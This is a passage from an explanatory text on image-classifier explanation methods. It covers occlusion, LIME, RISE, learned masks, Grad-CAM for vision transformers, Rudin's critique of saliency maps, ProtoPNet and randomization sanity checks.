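We can compare the four methods using the classifier that needs to detect only one of a cat's ears. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if at least one ear is visible and 0.1 if neither is.

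**Sliding occlusion**, introduced by Zeiler and Fergus, moves a grey square across the image and scores each place by how much the class probability falls when the square covers it. If either ear alone is enough for the classifier to recognise an animal, covering one ear at a time doesn't change the probability, so both ears score 0.

The number of runs depends on the step. Centring the square on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would take 50,176 runs. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29 by 29 pixel square three pixels at a time, which gives 66 by 66 positions, or 4,356 runs. A 64 by 64 pixel square with a step of eight needs only 441 if it stays inside the picture. The size of the square also affects the map, because a small square may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it,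 while a large one blurs the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as the best compromise.

The same group used occlusion to check Grad-CAM. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion maps, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The group concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network. But 0.254 is weak agreement, since a correlation of 1 would mean that the two maps ranked all places in the same order. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, as the cat's ears show.

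**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), hides several regions of the image at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model is its importance score, and LIME keeps only a limited number of superpixels, ten in the published examples.

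For the cat there are four combinations of visible and covered ears, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If all four count equally, the best linear model gives each ear a weight of 0.4, so LIME gives weight to the ears that sliding occlusion missed. But the same model predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the untouched photograph, because a linear formula can't represent the rule that at least one ear must be visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the classifier is highly nonlinear, and suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

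The default settings in the LIME code give about 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, a tiny sample of the $2^{50}$ possible combinations. In 2016, explaining one prediction by an Inception network took about ten minutes. The division into superpixels also fixes which regions can have their own score, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies how this choice affects explanations of classifiers for scanned documents. No set of superpixels can express a cue that belongs to the whole picture, such as the colour that leads a classifier to label sepia photographs "retro".

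**RISE** (randomized input sampling for explanation) dispenses with superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, create random grids of 7 by 7 cells in which each cell is on or off with equal probability. They enlarge each grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, crop it at a random offset and multiply the image by it, which dims the pixels under the "off" cells to zero. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is an average of the masks, weighted by the classifier's outputs:

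$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ masks, $f$ is the probability of the class, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets the score as the average prediction when the pixel is visible, except for the half-dimmed pixels at the edges of cells.

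If the masks cover each ear independently half the time, RISE gives both ears a score of 0.9. A patch of wallpaper has no effect on the classifier but still gets 0.7, the average over all four combinations of covered and visible ears. Only the differences between scores across the image are therefore informative.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a version of VGG and 8,000 for the 50-layer ResNet50. Too few masks leave random blotches in the map, especially when objects differ in size. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Because RISE uses nothing from inside the network, it can serve as a control for methods that do. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it to test whether access to a network's internals makes a method more faithful. If RISE does as well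 as a method built for that particular network, the access has not improved faithfulness.

**Learned masks** search for one good way of covering the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability collapse. Their mask $m$ is 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where they blur it fully, and they minimise

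$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

The first term measures how much of the image the mask removes, the second is the probability of class $c$ for the altered image $\Phi(x; m)$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For the cat, the best mask blurs both ears and nothing else. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite task of finding the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Either ear alone is enough for that. Two correct maps of the same decision can therefore differ in whether they mark the left ear as important.

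The search takes about 300 steps, each of which runs the network forwards and backwards. Fong and Vedaldi call the method model-agnostic, but it needs gradients, and Agarwal and Nguyen class it with the methods that require access to the network. The search also tends to find masks that fool the network without removing the object. In one early attempt the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of removing a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift the image slightly at each step. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) later removed the need to balance area against probability by fixing the mask's area and searching for the mask of that size with the strongest effect.

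### What goes in the gap

The choice of what to put in place of a covered region affects the result. Agarwal and Nguyen tested four ways of replacing the bird in 1,000 photographs. An Inception network that had recognised 92.3% of the original birds still named the right species in 26.4% of the photographs when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was grey, 8.9% when another network had painted in a plausible background, and 4.4% when it was random noise. Blurring evidently leaves some of the evidence in place. Even when they blurred entire images, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32.

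The noise itself may have caused the network's errors, so the low figure for noise doesn't make it the best replacement. Grey can also cause errors. In a photograph of a freight car, hiding part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out random superpixels lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. LIME would attribute much of that fall to the hidden background. Filling the hidden area with a generated background looks more natural, but the explanation then also depends on the network that generated it.

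### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM was designed for feature maps with rows and columns, which vision transformers don't have. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, turns a 224 by 224 image into 196 tokens, one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Most vision transformers also add a class token, which collects information from the patches. The last layer computes the class scores from this token.

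To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, a programmer can drop the class token, arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a feature map. Each layer offers several candidates for these maps, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the tokens at the end of the layer. The weights for the maps can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or from those of the class token. At the end of the last layer, only the class token affects the score, so the gradients of all the patch tokens are zero and a map weighted by them is blank. Earlier in the network, attention has already mixed information between patches, so a token's content may come from elsewhere in the image.

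In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how researchers handle these choices. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept those available from the journal *IEEE Access*, the NeurIPS conference and a public archive of computer vision conferences. Among the roughly 550 papers left, they identified 175 that actually applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer, and read them all.

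Of the 175 papers, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks. Another 18 cited work on transformers without stating that they had used its method, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Only the remaining 26 justified their version or named an earlier one that they followed, and they used 13 distinct methods. Six of these start from the token vectors and seven from attention weights, so methods with the same name measure different things.

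Wall and colleagues then computed a map for each combination of the available layers, quantities and weightings, using one photograph of a terrier that a single ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. This gave well over 100 maps. Some marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. If an author reports only "we used Grad-CAM", readers cannot tell whether the author chose the most convincing map, deliberately or not.

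The audit measures what papers report, which can differ from what the researchers did. Researchers who all ran the default settings of the same library may have computed the same thing without describing it. The audit also doesn't establish which version is most faithful or recommend one. In 135 of the papers the maps were only illustrations, but 23 used them as a working part of a larger system and 17 used them for measurement, where an unexplained choice can alter the results as well as the pictures.

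### The methods compared

The table covers the main methods as people use them on convolutional networks. The amounts of computation listed are typical for the settings described above, not fixed requirements.

| Method | Access needed | What the map measures | Resolution | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Gradients | Response of the class score to tiny pixel changes; guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals | Single pixels | One forward and one backward run |
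| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Each pixel's share of the change in output from a baseline | Single pixels | 20–300 forward and backward runs |
| CAM | Feature maps and final weights; the network must end in global average pooling | Each cell's share of the class score | Last feature map, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 | One forward run, after any retraining |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | Approximate support for the class in each cell | Same as CAM | One forward and part of a backward run |
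| Guided Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | Guided backpropagation, restricted to regions that Grad-CAM marks | Fine lines inside coarse regions | Grad-CAM plus guided backpropagation |
| Sliding occlusion | Outputs only | Fall in probability when a square covers each place | Depends on the square and the step | About 400–4,400 runs |
| LIME | Outputs only | Weight of each region in a fitted linear model | About 50 superpixels | About 1,000 runs |
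| RISE | Outputs only | Average probability when each pixel is visible | Smooth blobs from 7 by 7 masks | 4,000–8,000 runs |
| Learned masks | Outputs and gradients | Smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction | 28 by 28 mask | About 300 forward and backward runs |

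## Why does Cynthia Rudin say that saliency maps do not explain?

Rudin's case against saliency maps takes up three paragraphs and one figure of a paper mostly about criminal justice and medicine. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her image example uses a low-stakes task, naming what is in a photograph, because researchers often demonstrate explanation methods on such tasks.

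Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image the network used but not how the network used it, and that the maps for different classes can be nearly the same. She says researchers hide this similarity by showing only the map for the correct class. She also argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful to it. These objections are independent, and some apply much more to certain saliency methods than to others.

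### Where, but not how

Rudin writes in a figure caption, "Saliency does not explain anything except where the network is looking." In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare a saliency map to an estate agent who tells you that the roof and backyard determined the price of a house, without explaining how. A better agent shows you comparable houses and explains how their roofs and backyards led to the price.

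The comparison fits a map of absolute gradients, which shows only how much each pixel matters. It is less fair to integrated gradients. An agent using that method could say that the roof added $20,000 and the backyard took off $5,000 compared with a standard house. The buyer would still not know whether the roof added value because of its age, material or colour.

Sometimes a location is all the user needs. Rudin writes that the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" would never have gone unnoticed if its makers had used an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". A printed word is not evidence of disease, however the network uses it, so a map that highlighted the word would be enough to reveal the problem. Location helps much less when good and bad evidence lie in the same place, as when all the husky photographs happen to share a colour cast that tints the husky's muzzle.

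Maps may also draw people's attention to causes that have a location in the image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a user study from 2020, sorted the features that participants mentioned into those a map could highlight, such as fur patterns, and general attributes. It found that features a map could highlight made up 83.9% of an average participant's mentions when maps were present, a significantly larger share than without them. This helps only if the classifier's real reason is something a map can highlight.

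### The husky and the flute

Rudin's figure shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. She argues that if the first explains why the picture might contain a husky, the second explains equally well why it might contain a flute.

Neither the caption of the husky figure nor the text identifies the saliency method, the network or the reason for choosing the photograph. The caption credits only Chaofan Chen, one of Rudin's collaborators, and the source of the photograph. An earlier workshop version, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), had a different figure, a map for a picture that the network had labelled "cat", and also named no method. The husky figure therefore illustrates that the maps for two classes can coincide, but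 it isn't evidence of how often this happens or with which methods. Rudin expects it to happen often because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, a tendency that randomization tests can check.

*When saliency goes off on a tangent* (2021) compares maps for the two highest-ranked classes of the same photographs and concludes that neither SmoothGrad nor occlusion gave a meaningful picture of the second class. The comparison supports Rudin's charge against those two methods, although it was designed to promote a rival method.

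### Opposite reasons, identical maps

A small linear classifier shows how two classes can have identical maps for opposite reasons. Suppose it looks at three greyscale pixels and computes

$$S_{\text{husky}} = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

$$S_{\text{flute}} = -3x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.1x_3$$

Brightening the first pixel makes "husky" more likely and "flute" less likely, and brightening the second does the reverse. The absolute-gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues omits the signs of these effects, so it is $(3, 2, 0.1)$ for both classes.

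Take the image $(1, 0.5, 1)$. Its husky score is $3 - 1 + 0.1 = 2.1$ and its flute score is −2.1, so the classifier answers "husky" with a probability of 98.5%. These are the maps that different calculations give:

| Calculation | Map for "husky" | Map for "flute" |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | (3, 2, 0.1) | (3, 2, 0.1) |
| Gradient with its sign | (3, −2, 0.1) | (−3, 2, −0.1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1, 0.1) | (−3, 1, −0.1) |
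| Gradient times input, positive values only | (3, 0, 0.1) | (0, 1, 0) |

For the image $(0, 1, 1)$, the husky score is −1.9 and the flute score is 1.9, so the answer changes to "flute", but the absolute gradients are still $(3, 2, 0.1)$ for both classes. Someone who saw only that map could not tell which answer the classifier had given, or whether it was right. Rudin has this situation in mind when she warns that the explanations could be identical even if the model is always wrong.

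I made the weights exact opposites to keep the arithmetic simple, but the same thing happens in any two-class network if you compute the map for the probability instead of the class score.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and their gradients have equal absolute values.

With 1,000 classes the maps needn't match, but they have a lot in common. If $h_k$ are the activations that enter the last layer and $w_k^c$ are the weights of class $c$, then

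$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Only the weights depend on the class. If some pixels on the dog's outline strongly affect many of the activations, their derivatives will probably be large for many classes, positive for some and negative for others. Taking absolute values removes these signs, so the maps for different classes look more alike than the reasons behind them are.

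### Maps that separate the classes

One reply to Rudin is that a saliency map can keep the sign of its values. In the table above, every calculation that keeps the sign gives different maps for "husky" and "flute".

Grad-CAM shows only the support for a class. On the cat-and-dog photograph used by Selvaraju's group, its "cat" map marks the cat and its "dog" map marks the dog. The "dome" and "palace" maps from Zhou's group also differed. Rudin is right that the maps for several classes *could* be essentially the same, but these examples show that they aren't always.

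The cat and the dog are an easy case, though, because the evidence for each class is in a different part of the picture. Rudin's photograph shows a husky and no flute, but some pixels may still give the flute class a little support. In the three-pixel example, the positive-only flute map peaks at 1 and the husky map at 3, but if the software rescales each map to its own maximum, both peaks get the brightest colour.

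The choice between two similar breeds is even harder to explain, because the evidence for both is on the same head. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined how a version of ResNet50 tells Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. It displayed image crops for the six concepts that most supported each breed, but the two sets looked too similar to explain the choice. So a method that tries to show *what* the network responds to can fail to explain a choice between classes, just as a heat map can. Changing the images was more informative. Pasting a person into the lower right corner of sixty images lowered the average prediction for "husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the prediction for "malamute".

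Rudin's complaint about selective display changed between the two versions of her paper. In the workshop version, she criticised researchers for showing explanations only for images that the network had labelled correctly. In the later version, she criticises them for showing only the map for the correct class. She doesn't count how many papers do this. Simonyan's group selected test images at random but showed only the map for each image's highest-scoring class. Selvaraju's and Zhou's groups also showed maps for a second class. Researchers can easily print the map for the runner-up class next to the first one, and if the two look the same, the reader knows that neither explains why the classifier preferred one class to the other.

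### Must an explanation be unfaithful?

Rudin's broadest claim is that "Explanations must be wrong." She reasons that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

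Even perfect agreement between two models would not make one an explanation of the other, because they can reach the same predictions from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

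This argument is about explanations in the most common use of the word, which Rudin defines as separate models that are supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. LIME's linear model fits this definition, as does the substitute model that Baehrens's group used to compute their maps of handwritten digits, and either can misrepresent the real classifier.

A plain gradient, by contrast, doesn't come from a second model whose output could differ from the classifier's. Backpropagation differentiates the class score itself, and the result is exact apart from rounding. This also rules out the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica, because if the class score doesn't depend on a pixel at all, that pixel's derivative is 0.

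One can still treat the gradient as a simplified model of the network. *Bounded Logit Attention* places saliency maps among the methods that replace a network with a linear surrogate. Here the surrogate matches the network at a single image but may fail elsewhere. For the saturated one-input network at $x = 2$, it predicts an output of 1 everywhere, while the true output at $x = 0$ is 0. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the image but not the effect of removing the evidence altogether, so its faithfulness depends on which of the two a reader takes it to describe. Rudin and colleagues now include derivatives alongside approximation models in their definition of explainable AI, but the argument about 90% agreement doesn't carry over to derivatives just because both are called explainable AI.

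There is also a gap in the argument that a faithful explanation would have to equal the model. "This classifier ignores colour" could be accurate about a network with millions of weights without being a copy of it. The argument shows only that anything simpler than the model leaves something out. Rudin argues separately that even if the black box and the explanation are both correct, the explanation may omit so much that it makes no sense. She applies this point to saliency maps, and it is the better objection to them. An absolute-gradient map of the three-pixel classifier contains no error, but it omits the one fact that distinguishes a husky from a flute.

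Rudin suggests calling many of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. For a gradient map, "sensitivity" would be more accurate than either, because the map describes how the score responds to changes around one image.

### Does a dark region mean that the classifier ignored it?

Rudin grants saliency maps one use. They can help determine which part of an image the classifier leaves out or, in the workshop version, which part is irrelevant. Even this claim is too strong for several methods.

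A decisive input can have a gradient of 0 because of saturation, sliding occlusion can miss both of a cat's ears, and a dark cell in a Grad-CAM map may contain evidence against the class. Integrated gradients can also fail. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, the method assigns no attribution to the larger one, even though setting that input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

A dark region of a saliency map can also decide the classification. In the husky and flute classifier, the third pixel has a saliency of 0.1 and would look almost black next to the other two. For the image $(0.6, 0.9, 1)$, the first two pixels cancel out, as $1.8 - 1.8 = 0$, and the third alone makes the classifier answer "husky", with a probability of 55%.

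To find out whether a classifier ignores a region, one has to alter the region in several ways, alone and together with other parts of the image, and see whether the output changes. A dark patch on a saliency map is a reason to run this test, but it can't replace it.

### Rudin's alternative: ProtoPNet

Rudin proposes building networks that contain their own explanations. Her example for images is the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of birds from the training set, much as a birdwatcher might point out that the head looks like a sparrow's.

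ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length that represents a typical part of one species. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs.

For each prototype $p_j$, the network measures the distance to the vector $z$ in every cell, converts the distances to similarity scores and keeps the highest:

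$$s_j = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is large for a close match and approaches 0 for a poor one. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If we ignore $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

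The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} \, s_j$$

For a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the head with a score of 6.499 and another matched the wing with a score of 4.392. If both weights were 1, these matches would add 10.891 points to the class score, a sum that a reader can check.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each training image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cells close to the prototypes of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype can then be shown as a picture, because it is the network's encoding of part of that photograph. The third adjusts the weights of the final sum. A species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1 and all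 others with −0.5, and this stage pushes the negative weights towards 0 so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is this bird because it doesn't look like that one".

For Rudin's husky image, a network of this kind could produce different explanations for the two classes even if it used the same part of the image for both. It might match the muzzle closely to a husky's muzzle from the training set and only weakly to the keys of a flute. The user would see both comparisons and their scores, and so would learn how the network used the muzzle, which Rudin says saliency maps don't show.

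Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNets with ordinary networks that had the same convolutional layers. They trained both on photographs cropped to the bird, and averaged the accuracy over three runs:

| Convolutional layers from | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
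| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

The largest loss in accuracy is 3.5 points, which raises the error rate from 18.5% to 22%, or by about a fifth. The VGG networks improved. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, but tripled the number of prototypes to read. On uncropped photographs, three single ProtoPNets reached between 72.7% and 75.7%, their combination reached 80.8%, and the best attention-based network in the same comparison reached 86.5%.

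Rudin describes prototype networks as approximately as accurate as the black boxes they come from, and the 2021 paper says that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She also argues that a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand, though she acknowledges that such a model may be hard to find.

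### Similar to the network, similar to a person

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network's measure of similarity resembles ours. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether images that look similar to people also score as similar in the network, and vice versa, using three ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

First they looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people don't see as similar. They took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, and added noise designed to move the match to the stomach. The noise changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now computed a strong similarity between the stomach and the head prototype.

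This experiment requires an adversary who computes the noise on purpose, but the same group's other experiment requires only a badly assembled dataset. Hoffmann's group chose half of the 200 species at random, saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEGs, and trained new networks on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. The networks found strong and sensible-looking matches for compressed test photographs of these species. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy also fell.

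The networks had evidently learned to use the traces of compression. But their explanation for a compressed photograph would still have been that this head looks like that head, with no mention of compression. Rudin's objection to saliency maps applies almost word for word, because the explanation shows the right place but not what the network used there.

Hoffmann and colleagues use their results to urge caution, but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust, though less accurate. They worry most about medical images, because anybody can see that a stomach isn't a head, but few people could spot the equivalent mistake in a scan.

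In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on ProtoPNet and its successors and found the same gap, that a match between a patch and a prototype doesn't specify whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. Some successors try to address this, for example by showing several patches per prototype or by separating colour from the other features, but the reviewers consider the problem unsolved. They also report prototypes that depict the background, duplicate prototypes, and prototypes that differ between training runs. They describe adoption as limited and predictive performance as not yet competitive, which is hard to reconcile with Rudin's view that interpretability needn't reduce accuracy.

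Rudin and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2021. They discuss prototypes that capture something undesirable, such as text in a medical image, and list replacing them as an open problem. They also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones, and concede that a person may not understand how a network gets from an image to its features. ProtoPNet is interpretable from the similarity scores onwards, but the convolutional layers that determine similarity are as opaque as those of any other network.

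That is still an advantage over a saliency map, because the scores and weights produce the answer, and a prototype of printed text at least gives a doctor something definite to object to. But while ProtoPNet shows which training patch it matched to part of the image, it doesn't show what the two have in common.

### ProtoPNet's own heat maps

ProtoPNet draws a heat map to show which part of a photograph matched a prototype. It enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and puts a box around the pixels in the top 5%. The same enlargement makes class activation maps blurry, and it has the same weakness here. The 49 scores are part of the network's computation, but enlarging them to pixels is a step added for the viewer.

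*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) calls the enlargement coarse and spatially imprecise. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), the box can be in a wildly inaccurate part of the image, for instance when several cells have nearly the same high score. The top 5% of pixels may then be in separate places, and a rectangle around them all also includes whatever is between them.

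*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compared the standard boxes with patches from two methods that trace a similarity score back to the pixels, SmoothGrad and a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to prototypes. Both gave more faithful patches than the standard method of enlarging the grid. In some photographs the standard method missed the bird entirely, which made the network appear to rely on the background. Most of this apparent bias disappeared with the other two methods. The problem was smaller for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree, a successor that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, partly because ProtoPNet's photographs were cropped and contained less background.

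So an inherently interpretable network needed a post hoc saliency method to show accurately which part of the image it was using. Even a well-placed box may leave out pixels that matter, because each cell of the last grid depends on a larger area of the photograph than the block it stands for. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests for this. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the benchmark alters the background and measures how much the prototype's activation changes. A large change means that the network is comparing the prototype with more of the picture than the box encloses.

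## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

A classifier's answers depend on its training, so a map that explains those answers should change when the training is undone. A randomization test checks this by replacing the learned weights or the training labels with random ones, computing the map again and comparing the two maps. When Adebayo and colleagues ran such tests in 2018, some popular methods gave nearly the same map for a trained network and an untrained one. Later researchers explained much of this result mathematically, found a bug in one part of it, and disagreed about what the tests measure.

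Adebayo's group also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no training data and no information about the classifier, so it can't explain why a network labeled an image "husky". Yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps for Inception v3, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who expects the network to have used the bird will be satisfied by any picture that outlines the bird. The comparison also supports Rudin's suspicion about edges, since a photograph has the same edges whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

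### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In the weight test, Adebayo's group replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers one layer after another, starting at the class scores and working back towards the pixels. They call this cascading randomization. At each step they computed a new map and compared it with the original. After 17 steps, none of what Inception v3 had learned was left. In a second version they randomized a single layer and left the rest as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on. Both versions gave similar results.

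They used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), they used two smaller kinds of network, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers.

Adebayo's group used four measures to score the similarity of two maps. The first two are rank correlations, which measure how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance, once with the signs of the scores and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, the group compared gradient maps of 50 photographs to random noise, and all four scores were close to 0.

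The label test randomizes the training labels rather than the network's weights. Adebayo's group shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 3, and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorizing the pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones, so it hasn't learned what distinguishes a 7 from a 3. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The group ran this test on pictures of digits and clothing but not on ImageNet.

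| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object's outline stays visible, but the signs scramble | Outline stays visible, but signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as support |

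Guided Grad-CAM also stayed almost unchanged in the weight test. The group then trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and computed guided backpropagation maps for it and for a copy with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who found the trained network's map convincing would also have been convinced by the random one.

A map can change enough to pass the test without becoming pure noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the SmoothGrad map of a bird turned into "a noisy edge detector" as the weights became random.

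### Why edges appear without training

Adebayo's group traced the edges to the way a convolutional network works. They analysed a network with one filter of 3 by 3 weights, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative of its output with respect to a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q \,\in\, \{-1,0,1\}} w_{pq} \; a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

where $w_{pq}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The brightness of the pixels doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only through the pattern of active and inactive units around the pixel. Two evenly lit areas usually have uniform patterns, while the boundary between them has a different one.

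A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take the brightnesses 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and an arbitrary filter with the weights 1, −3 and 1. In the dark stretch the filter's sum is $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, and in the bright stretch it is −5. Both are negative, so the ReLU blocks them. Only at the last dark pixel is the sum positive, at $1 - 3 + 5 = 3$. The gradient is therefore

$$(0,\ 0,\ 1,\ -3,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

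and the saliency map marks the boundary, although nobody has trained the filter to find anything. Not every filter does this. One with only positive weights would be active everywhere on this row and give every pixel away from the ends the same derivative. But random weights usually include both signs, and a network has many filters. Adebayo's group only suggest that something similar happens when a network stacks many such layers.

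### The image inside the map

Gradient times input and integrated gradients keep the outline in another way, by multiplying by the image. Suppose a row of five pixels has the values $(0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$, a white stroke on a black background. Multiplying it by the random numbers $(0.3, -0.8, 0.5, -0.9, 0.2)$ gives $(0, 0, 0.5, -0.9, 0)$. Any other random numbers would also leave scores only on the stroke. If the map shows absolute values, it will look like the stroke whatever the network has learned. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map, and that the findings for images don't transfer directly to text.

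For a linear classifier the product is exact. If the score is $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ at every point between the baseline and the image, and integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i$$

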